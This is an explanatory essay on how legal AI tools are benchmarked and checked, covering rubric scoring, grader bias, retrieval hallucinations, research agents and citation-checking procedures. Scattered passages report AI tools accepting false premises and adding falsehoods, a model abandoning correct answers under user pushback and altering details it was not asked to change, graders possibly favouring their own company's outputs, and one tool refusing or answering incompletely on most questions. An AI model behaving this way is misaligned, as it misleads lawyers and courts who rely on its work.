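Grupen and colleagues defend the rule with the example of a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal. They argue that the report isn't 80% useful, because either of the missing risks could change the price or surface after the deal closes. The buyer also can't tell from the report which two are missing. An average score hides this problem, much as an error rate per citation hides the chance that a brief contains at least one fake case.

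The strict rule treats all criteria alike, however. LAB's rubrics include formatting choices as well as legal conclusions, so a report with one formatting fault, which a partner would fix in a minute, gets the same zero as a report that missed the largest risk in the deal. Artificial Lawyer argues that agents don't need to reach 99.9% to be useful if an experienced lawyer supervises them. That lawyer mainly needs to know how long it takes to find and fix the errors, which an all-pass rate doesn't measure.

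The rule also magnifies mistakes in the test itself. Harvey found 17 criteria in its private set that no one could have met, and removed them. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks were impossible, and a perfect lawyer would have scored 86%. Vals AI also found that the software that prepared documents for the graders dropped tracked changes, so the graders couldn't see the insertions and deletions in a marked-up contract.

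Grading errors matter for the same reason. Suppose each of three graders wrongly fails 1% of criteria. Each grader would then pass a flawless document on all 62 of its criteria only 54% of the time (0.99^62), and averaging the three graders' verdicts would still give 54%. If the panel instead decided each criterion by majority vote, and the graders erred independently, the document would pass 98% of the time. Grading errors may therefore account for some of the gap between today's scores and 100%.

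All-pass scoring suits work that nobody will review, but it is a poor measure of how much time a model saves a lawyer who reviews everything. Artificial Analysis helps by also publishing a near-pass rate, which counts documents that miss one or two criteria and contain no material hallucination. It would be better to copy the programming benchmark FrontierCode and give zero only for failing an essential requirement. A legal rubric could treat finding each planted risk as essential and formatting as optional. It would also help to know how often a good junior lawyer passes, since legal reviewers might be as hard to please as the programmers in METR's study, who rejected many human-written changes.

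### JudgmentBench: scoring documents or comparing them

Some lawyers doubt that any checklist can capture good legal work. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) argues that pass-or-fail criteria reward a memo for mentioning the right legal standard, whether or not it applies the standard well. Alexander works at Thomson Reuters, where experienced lawyers reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks that would each take a person about six hours. They preferred its work, done in under eight minutes, to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. The result is impressive, but it comes from the company that sells the product.

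*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, tested the doubt about checklists by having lawyers grade the same kinds of document both by scoring each one against a rubric and by choosing the better of two. To see which method works better, the researchers needed documents whose quality they knew. They took 30 tasks from an older Harvey collection, 16 on business deals and 14 on litigation, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions varied six qualities together, including depth of analysis, completeness and willingness to take a position. Claude wrote 50 versions for each task and level.

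Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, took part. On each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with the rubric or made the three possible comparisons between them. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. The researchers then combined the lawyers' answers for each task into a ranking of the three levels and compared it with the intended one, using a rank correlation:

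*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items in the ranking and *d* is how many places each item is from where it should be. With three levels, the formula simplifies to 1 minus a quarter of the sum of *d*². A perfect ranking scores 1. If the lawyers swap "good" and "intermediate", two items are each one place off, so the sum is 2 and the score is 0.5. A reversed ranking scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

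Comparisons averaged 0.908, so they put the levels in almost the right order on most tasks. Rubrics averaged 0.150, which is little better than random. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per judgement against 4.73 for a rubric.

These numbers make single comparisons look more reliable than they were. An individual lawyer chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores gave the right order 54.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The combined result is more reliable because each pair of levels in a task had 17 comparisons on average. If every lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. A firm that asks one partner to compare two products on one memo will not get close to 0.908.

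Combining rubric scores didn't help in the same way. About three quarters of the time, two documents from different levels got the same points on a given criterion. The researchers checked 84 criteria and found that 80% dealt with the six qualities they had varied, but mostly with completeness, so a memo can't earn points for better judgement under a rubric like that.

The most serious weakness of the experiment is that Claude's better answers were nearly always longer. In 99.3% of the pairs, choosing the longer document would have meant choosing the "better" one. To find out how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 of their earlier comparisons, but replaced the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now tended to prefer the longer, weaker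 document.

If length helped the excellent document at first as much as it hurt it later, the effect of length is half the fall in its win rate, or 13.3 percentage points. Length would then account for about two thirds of the original 20.3-point lead over chance. The remaining 7 points would give a win rate of 57%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures cover different sets of pairs. This adjustment may remove too much, since a longer memo can be better because it covers more. But the experiment can't separate good analysis from mere length, and the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is much weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks.

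The results by experience suggest the same thing. The lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the intended winner 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or valued things that the instructions to Claude left out. But this is weak evidence, because there were only seven lawyers in the senior group and three in the most junior.

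The study also covered only American law and large-firm work, with one set of rubrics. Harvey, which employs one of the researchers, supplied the tasks. Most importantly for legal accuracy, the researchers did not plant false citations or misstated holdings. Lawyers who compare two memos without opening the sources may well prefer the one that cites the more impressive invented case. Comparison seems useful for judging how well a memo is argued, but checking whether it is true still requires the sources.

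### Can models do the grading?

Nearly all the scores above come from model graders. All eight that Yang and colleagues tried recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level document 89.0% of the time, far more often than the lawyers, but a program that counted words would have scored 99.3%, so the result doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a lawyer.

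With rubrics, GPT-5.4 ordered the documents correctly only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It gave the better documents more points for what they contained but also deducted more for errors and irrelevant material, on average 3.0 points from an excellent document and 1.9 from an intermediate one. GPT-5.4 may have been too harsh on long documents, or the longer documents may have contained more errors, in which case the deductions were right and the label "excellent" was wrong. For human graders, leaving out the deductions made little difference.

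Model graders may also favour work by models from their own company. Artificial Analysis found only minimal favouritism, and it uses graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI so that any bias partly cancels out. Averaging their scores can't remove a bias they all share, such as scoring long documents too highly, so testers still need some human grading.

Human grading is expensive. The lawyers in JudgmentBench spent about 242 hours on their judgements. Yang and colleagues value this time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, using rates of $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company. Their rubrics had 13 criteria on average. At the same pace per criterion, a document with 60 criteria would take about 22 minutes to grade.

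Software tests cost almost nothing to repeat. Lawyers would need about three hours to grade eight attempts at one LAB task, and a model in training would learn from those grades only once. Grading all 44 models on Vals AI's list by hand would take about 1,900 hours and cost between $240,000 and $1.9 million. Having lawyers regrade one document in twenty would be more realistic. It would take under 100 hours, cost about $12,000 at the lower rate, and show whether the model graders can be trusted with the rest.

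## Giving a model legal sources and letting it search

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for legal sources and gives them to a language model so that it does not have to recall the law from training. This prevents many errors but creates new ones, because the system can retrieve the wrong document or the model can misinterpret a relevant one.

### How retrieval works

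Suppose a lawyer in Manhattan asks whether an airline's bankruptcy extends the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, the central question in *Mata*. A typical system answers in five steps.

1. In advance, the developer splits court decisions and statutes into short passages.
2. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
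3. When the question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, sometimes after filtering them by court or date.
5. The model writes an answer based on the question and the passages, and cites them.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

*S* = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + …) / (length of *q* × length of *p*)

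Here *q* is the question's list of numbers and *p* is the passage's. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A simple embedding might have only three numbers. The first is 1 if a text deals with bankruptcy, the second if it deals with air travel, and the third if it deals with time limits. The question deals with all three, so its list is (1, 1, 1).

| Passage from | Embedding | Similarity | Status in Manhattan |
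|---|---|---|---|
| *Ireland* | (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | Not binding |
| *Fishman* | (0, 1, 1) | 0.82 | Binding |
| *Halmos* | (0, 1, 1) | 0.82 | No longer good law on this point |

Real embeddings have far more numbers, and none has such a clear meaning, but they have the same weakness. *Fishman* and *Halmos* get the same score because they discuss the same subject, although they reached opposite conclusions and only *Fishman* is still good law in that jurisdiction.

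Some systems use keyword search instead. A popular formula called BM25 ranks passages by how often they contain the question's words, and gives rare words more weight. It finds exact terms such as "Montreal Convention" well but can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the question.

### Where retrieval fails

For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in spring 2024 and published examples of the errors they found.

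The tools sometimes retrieved the wrong documents. One question concerned the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with mistakes of fact in criminal trials, but Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Another question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To search well, the tool first had to identify the legal issue.

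In other cases the tool found the right document but misstated its contents. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognised players' full rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Several other Westlaw answers stated the opposite of what a court had held.

Lexis+ AI also presented a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. An overruling decision usually describes the old rule in detail, so a search for that rule can easily return the decision that overruled it. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's software added citations after the model had written the answer, and left out cases marked as bad law. If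 so, readers saw the overruled rule without the citation that could have alerted them to the error.

Finally, a tool can fail to correct a false premise in a question. One question relied on the false claim that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the claim and added more false information about the case.

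The researchers estimated how common each cause was by comparing each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

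Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw often found useful documents and then drew the wrong conclusion from them.

### The Stanford study and the vendors' objections

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested companies' marketing claims about their legal research tools. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not select only questions that the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

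Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI on slightly more, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without search hallucinated more often than all three. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and with proper support, compared with 42% for Westlaw and about 20% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI's figure was low mainly because it refused to answer or gave an incomplete answer 62% of the time.

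Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long with the same number of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. The original version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research.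 Both points were fair, but the researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to that product. The company then let them test AI-Assisted Research, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters responded that AI-Assisted Research had been about 90% accurate in internal tests. He thought the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely ask. This probably explains some of the difference, since 30 of the 202 questions were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. But the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, including bar exam practice questions. Magesh and colleagues point out that only the vendors know what customers ask. They set out to check whether retrieval had solved the problem, which it clearly had not, rather than to estimate the error rate for a typical query.

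LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that "hallucination-free" applied to linked citations, which a user can click to open. Magesh and colleagues replied that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also pass this test. LexisNexis had a better argument about timing, because it released a new version of its system in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing the old one. All these figures are now out of date and shouldn't guide anyone choosing a product today.

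### Errors per claim and per answer

A newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), shows that the problem remains, although it did not test commercial products. It examined eight systems, each pairing one of four language models with one of two search methods, BM25 or the embedding-based E5. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. The table shows the share of claims found unsupported and the share of answers with at least one such claim.

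| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| BM25 with Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 with Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims in each answer on the GDPR, so even an error rate of 1.5% per claim affects many answers. If the errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one, which is close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues found. Most flawed answers contained a single unsupported claim, so a reader who spot-checked two or three claims would probably miss it.

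Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. Some of these figures can't be right as described. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 6.1% of claims, but the ordinary rate, which should include every contradicted claim, is only 1.2%. Either the claims were checked against different evidence for each rate or the data contain a mistake, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

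False premises have a clearer effect. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it has no such requirement. Many systems accepted the premise and based their answer on it. The main test had only 13 such questions, too few to be informative, but a legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, including many more with false premises. Averaged over the six systems that answered the new set, 29% of answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR contained a hallucination, compared with 19% for general research questions. For the civil code, the rates were 31% and 19%.

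Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the tools did best on questions with false premises. The two studies used different systems and questions. Magesh and colleagues also gave credit to a tool that declined to answer because it had found no relevant source, which seems reasonable because such a response does not mislead the user.

### Agents that keep searching

The systems in Das and colleagues' study retrieve documents and then answer. An agent can read what it finds and search again, as a human researcher would. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tested 13 models this way. The models could search the web and CourtListener, open pages, and look up passages in documents they had saved, with up to three hours per question.

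Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 questions about American law. Each question took about four attorney-hours to prepare and came with a model answer, a list of sources and a rubric with about nine criteria. An agent passed a question only if it met every criterion and every link it cited was valid and led to the right authority.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an all-pass rate of 42.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 40.0%, and the weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 12.6%. The gap between the top two could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points, so its failed answers were often nearly complete. But across all models, about 41% of failures involved one of the most important criteria, such as the main legal conclusion. Of all answers, 4.3% met every criterion and failed only because of a bad source.

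GPT-5.4 graded the answers. To check its reliability, three attorneys and the model marked the same 341 rubric items. Drozdov and colleagues report 83.4% agreement among the attorneys and 87.4% agreement between GPT-5.4 and the attorneys' majority. They conclude that the model is at least as consistent as an attorney, but they describe the 83.4% both as agreement with the majority and as agreement between pairs of attorneys. If it refers to pairs, the attorneys matched the majority about 92% of the time on average, partly because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority, and the model would look somewhat less consistent than an attorney.

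Without tools, Opus 4.8's all-pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and the average model lost 22.5 points. The weakest model with tools beat the strongest one without them. These results are strong evidence that models should look up the law instead of relying on memory.

Searching more did not help in the same way. Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and passed only 15.5%. GPT-5.5 cost $7.34 per question, and Opus 4.8 cost $2.97. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show whether the same model would improve with more time.

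The agents had the most trouble with questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. They passed 20.4% of these and 29.9% of the others. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, which is encouraging because the 2024 tools handled overruled cases poorly. Pass rates ranged from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law.

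Scores have risen since then. A live ranking, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), uses 208 of the questions. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, one question ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 scored 43.8% on the same questions, so the best score has risen by 12 points, but the leader still fails nearly half the questions. Price is still a poor guide to performance. Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Opus 5.5 took almost two hours, cost $23.61 and scored five points lower.

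### Why searching corrects fewer errors than running code

A coding agent runs its program, sees which test fails and tries again. A legal research agent also works in a loop, but its searches return documents rather than a test result showing whether its conclusion is correct.

One of the benchmark's public questions shows the difference. A Virginia haulage company chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to the haulage company. Four months later the cooling systems failed, and the manufacturer then went bankrupt without repairing them. The question is whether the haulage company can stop paying rent. According to an answer published by Vals AI, it can't. Under Virginia law this is a "finance lease", and the customer's promise to pay becomes irrevocable once it accepts the goods.

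Suppose an agent missed the rule on finance leases and concluded that the company could stop paying because the trailers were defective. It could run 50 more searches and find plenty of real law on defective goods that all seemed to support its answer. It would discover the mistake only if it found the finance lease rule and recognised that it applied. With code, a failing test would have shown that something was wrong, even if the agent didn't know the cause.

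Searching can still expose an invented case or a misquotation. But when a model searches for contrary decisions and finds none, the result doesn't show whether none exist or the model used the wrong search terms.

If an agent has a 42.9% chance of answering correctly and makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.571^5, or about 94%. A reliable test would let the agent pick out a correct answer instead of guessing which of the five to submit. The benefit of a test would be smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and so its attempts are not independent.

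The agents' work on the trailer question fits this explanation. Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight valid authorities, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and met all 12, but cited no sources, so it failed. Both submitted their answers without any sign that something was missing. Software that checks finished documents could easily have caught Kimi's lack of citations, but the criterion Opus missed would have been much harder to detect.

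### Lawyers and research tools

Lawyers also make research mistakes, so a tool's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (July 2025) tested ChatGPT, three legal research products and a group of lawyers on 200 research questions. The lawyers were not allowed to use generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of each score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

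The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, at about 80%, but the specialist products scored six points higher on average for their sources. Most of the products did much worse on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these. The lawyers scored higher on four of the ten types of question and were less likely to score zero.

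Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers won the rest by an average of 9. Those margins would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual gap was 5 to 9 points, so the margins are hard to interpret. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for leaving things out. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have made the products look better than the market as a whole.

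Most lawyers would use such a tool and then correct its work, and randomised trials come closer to testing that kind of use. In the first trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some law students GPT-4 without retrieval. These students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested newer tools. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at two American universities each completed six tasks, such as writing a memo or drafting a contract. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers), and two with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval). The researchers assigned the tools to tasks at random, so differences between the students should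 not have biased the results.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. Students introduced no more hallucinations with Vincent AI than without AI, while o1-preview deepened their analysis. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that a tool combining retrieval with a reasoning model could do better still, and the research agents of 2026 combine the two.

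Magesh and colleagues had worried that checking every claim would cancel out the time saved. The trial suggests that it doesn't have to, although the gains depend on how carefully the students checked. The students also had no clients or law licence to lose. Experienced lawyers might gain less because they already know more of the law, or more because they notice bad answers faster.

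## Checking a legal document before it is filed

Even a good research tool produces drafts with errors, so someone has to check the document before a court sees it. The procedure below, for American case law, begins with quick lookups and ends with questions that need a lawyer's judgement.

### The procedure

1. List every citation, including those in footnotes and short references such as "Id. at 809", which points back to the source just cited. Software can extract most of them. A person should compare the list with the document, because a citation that isn't on the list gets no further checks.
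2. Look up each case in a legal database to confirm that it exists. Software does this well. If the lookup fails, a person should try another database or the court's own files, and delete the citation if the decision still doesn't turn up.
3. Compare the name, court and year with the database entry. Software can flag differences, and a person decides whether they matter. "Fuentes v. Shervin" is a typing error for *Fuentes v. Shevin*, but a completely different name means the citation is false.
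4. Open the opinion. Software can fetch it, but a person should make sure that it is the full decision and not a summary, and that the relevant passage comes from the majority and not from a dissenting judge.
5. Find each quotation, compare it with the original word for word, and check the page number. Software can match the words. A person should read the sentences around them, where the court may go on to limit or reject the quoted rule.
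6. Decide whether the case supports the statement. A model can point to the relevant passage and suggest an answer, but a person has to read the passage and decide.
7. Check whether the case is still good law. Westlaw's KeyCite and Lexis' Shepard's flag later decisions that criticise or overrule it. A person has to read those decisions to see whether they affect the point in the brief.
8. Look for contrary authority. Software can search for decisions that went the other way. A person has to judge whether the search was wide enough and decide how to answer what it found.

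*How AI introduces errors into your documents* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes a similar routine. Ehrlich, a California appeals lawyer, goes through the citations in each brief one by one and opens every case in Westlaw, which runs KeyCite automatically. Westlaw's QuickCheck tool also compares quotations with the opinions, but it checks only words inside quotation marks, so it can't detect a misstated holding.

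Whether a source supports a statement can depend on one word. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment about lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI, describes a barrister who wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house someone who is waiting for a review of a homelessness decision. The section exists and covers that situation, but it says only that the council "may" do so.

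People can easily neglect to search for contrary authority, because a model will usually find a case for whatever proposition they ask about. Ehrlich warns against stopping at that case. A lawyer who confirms only that it supports the proposition may never see the decisions against it. In England, solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome, including unhelpful ones.

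The check should cover the final version. Ehrlich has found that when a model revises a draft, it can change details nobody asked it to change, such as a date, a dollar amount or which party is the plaintiff. Microsoft Word's "compare" feature shows these changes.

### How well do automatic checkers work?

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested how much of this work an agent can do. They took 1,000 short excerpts from their collection of old federal appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them. They also included 300 hand-checked, model-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study, most of which were wrong.

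The agents worked on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts and could search CourtListener and the web. GPT-5 ran in software that the researchers adapted for the task, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The table shows each agent's recall (the share of real errors it found) and precision (the share of its warnings that were right).

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
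|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but most of its warnings were wrong. Claude Code's warnings were much more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Its 3.6% figure for pincites looks like a misprint because the published margin of error is 14 points either way. However, a much higher figure would be inconsistent with Claude Code's overall recall.

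The perfect scores for non-existent citations are less impressive because Liu and colleagues created these citations by naming series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". *Varghese* was cited to a real volume of a real series, so an agent would have had to look it up. Most of the misrepresentations were also probably easier to detect than those in a modern brief, because about 60% came from the 2023 models in the earlier study.

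Wrong pincites were hard to catch partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 also ran out of steps, which accounted for 37% of the errors it missed. It wasted many steps repeating searches that had already failed. Another 31% of its misses came from mistakes such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format.

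More steps would probably help, but real briefs are much longer than the excerpts, half of which had at most two citations. GPT-5 took about 15 steps per excerpt, so a brief with 100 citations could take it 750 steps or more. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

### Checking a claim against the opinion

An agent in the Princeton test had to find an opinion before judging whether it supported a claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested that judgement separately by giving seven models the full text of opinions from New York's highest court. Its 3,396 claims imitate the short notes lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the treaty bars local pausing rules)". For each claim, a model had to decide whether the opinion supported it, contradicted it or did not address it.

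The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 81% of the time. Demir and Canbaz also used Gemini 3 Flash to help build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of the claims it did not address. Llama accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims. A model can spot a contradiction by finding one conflicting passage, but it has to check the whole opinion to establish that nothing in it supports a claim.

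The hardest claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the opinion never cited. The models classified only 72% of these correctly on average. They also had some trouble with claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissent, or a dissent's view to the majority, and classified 86% of those correctly.

Some of the errors are debatable. One opinion referred to a traffic offence only by its section number, and the claim described it as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Many models accepted the claim, as a lawyer might, but the test counted this as a mistake because the description was not in the opinion. Filling gaps from memory like this would be dangerous if the model's memory were wrong.

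Demir and Canbaz suggest having several models vote. This would protect against a weak model, but on 4.7% of the claims at least four of the seven models were wrong, so a majority vote could be wrong up to that often. Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong about 3% of the time.

### False alarms in a real brief

About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton dataset are false, many more than in a typical brief. A checker's precision depends heavily on this share, because any correct citation can be wrongly flagged as false.

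These estimates of how often each checker raises a false alarm assume that it checked the whole dataset of 1,107 false citations and 3,392 correct ones. GPT-5 would have found 84.4% of the false citations, or 934. Only 40.8% of its warnings are right, so it would have given about 2,290 warnings, including 1,356 false alarms, or 0.40 per correct citation. The same calculation for Claude Code gives 218 false alarms, or 0.064 per correct citation.

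The next table applies these rates to a brief with 100 citations.

| False citations in the brief | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 41% | 15.7 | 4.8 | 76% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 38.0 | 10% | 3.1 | 6.1 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 39.6 | 2% | 0.6 | 6.4 | 9% |

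If the brief contained five false citations, nine in ten of GPT-5's warnings would be false alarms. At five minutes each, a lawyer would spend more than three hours checking GPT-5's false alarms and about half an hour checking Claude Code's. But Claude Code would miss about two of the five false citations, while GPT-5 would usually miss at most one.

The calculation assumes that the checkers perform as well on whole briefs as on excerpts, that the brief has the same mix of error types, and that the test excerpts resemble the rest of the dataset. It also counts every false alarm as a warning about a correct citation. Liu and colleagues scored passages, so an agent that flagged both an invented case and the sentence it supported could get one correct warning and one false alarm. The true false-alarm rates for correct citations are therefore probably lower, but precision would still fall sharply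 as errors became rarer.

Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real errors. For example, the agents found human mistakes in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 216 that should have been to volume 276.

### Two ways to confirm a fake case

Finding a case's name in a genuine court opinion does not prove that the case is real. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* in CourtListener, it searched the web, found a later federal decision that cited the case, and marked the citation as correct. The citation was correct, but the same reasoning would have confirmed the fabricated case *Varghese*, because Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata* discusses it by name.

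For a few days, even the commercial databases made this mistake easier to make. Castel had attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, and UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links to other fake cases. They soon replaced the text with an image. Both now try not to link fake citations, though each has sometimes linked one to the real case with the same volume and page number. The Fifth Circuit has since mentioned *Varghese* as a warning, so a search for the name can lead to at least two real opinions.

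A checker can open the cited decision itself instead of relying on a later court's citation to it. Such a citation is useful evidence that the case exists, but judges have occasionally relied on fake cases too.

The other mistake is to ask a second chatbot whether the first one was right. If the second chatbot can't search, it can rely only on its memory. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 without tools found 58.2% of the errors, and 36.9% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer who relied on it alone would have filed the remaining errors, about two in five.

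Asking the same chatbot in the same conversation is probably worse. Ehrlich finds that a model tends to defend an argument it helped write, and may abandon a correct answer if the lawyer objects confidently. In one of his projects, another AI tool wrongly stated that the Supreme Court had agreed to review a key case. He corrected the error, but his model kept repeating it in later sessions until he opened a new chat without access to the project's history. In a new chat, the model still needs access to the sources.

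### Why people skip checks

Lawyers who have filed fake citations often say they lacked time. Liu and colleagues cite filings and rulings from three cases in which lawyers said this. The excuse is plausible, since a full check means opening every cited case, but a lawyer facing sanctions also has a reason to blame a busy schedule.

Ehrlich offers another explanation. Experienced lawyers proofread by noticing what looks wrong, and an invented quotation looks right. Before AI, a lawyer had usually found the case and copied the quotation from it, so proofreading only had to catch copying mistakes. With a model's draft, nobody may have opened the case. Reading the draft more carefully doesn't help, and expertise can make errors harder to notice, because an expert easily fills in the expected legal rule while reading.

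He nearly filed such an error himself. A brief cited a real case three times, and he had checked the first two mentions. The third included a short quotation that accurately summarized the holding, but the model had invented the words. He noticed only because he checked that quotation just before passing the brief to his paralegal.

This is one lawyer's experience, not an experiment, but some court cases show the same misplaced trust. In *Campos*, a California case from March 2026, a lawyer's opponent reported that he could not find the cases she had cited. According to Ehrlich, she accused him of incompetence, although her AI tool had invented the cases. But the law students' results with Vincent AI suggest that over-reliance isn't inevitable.

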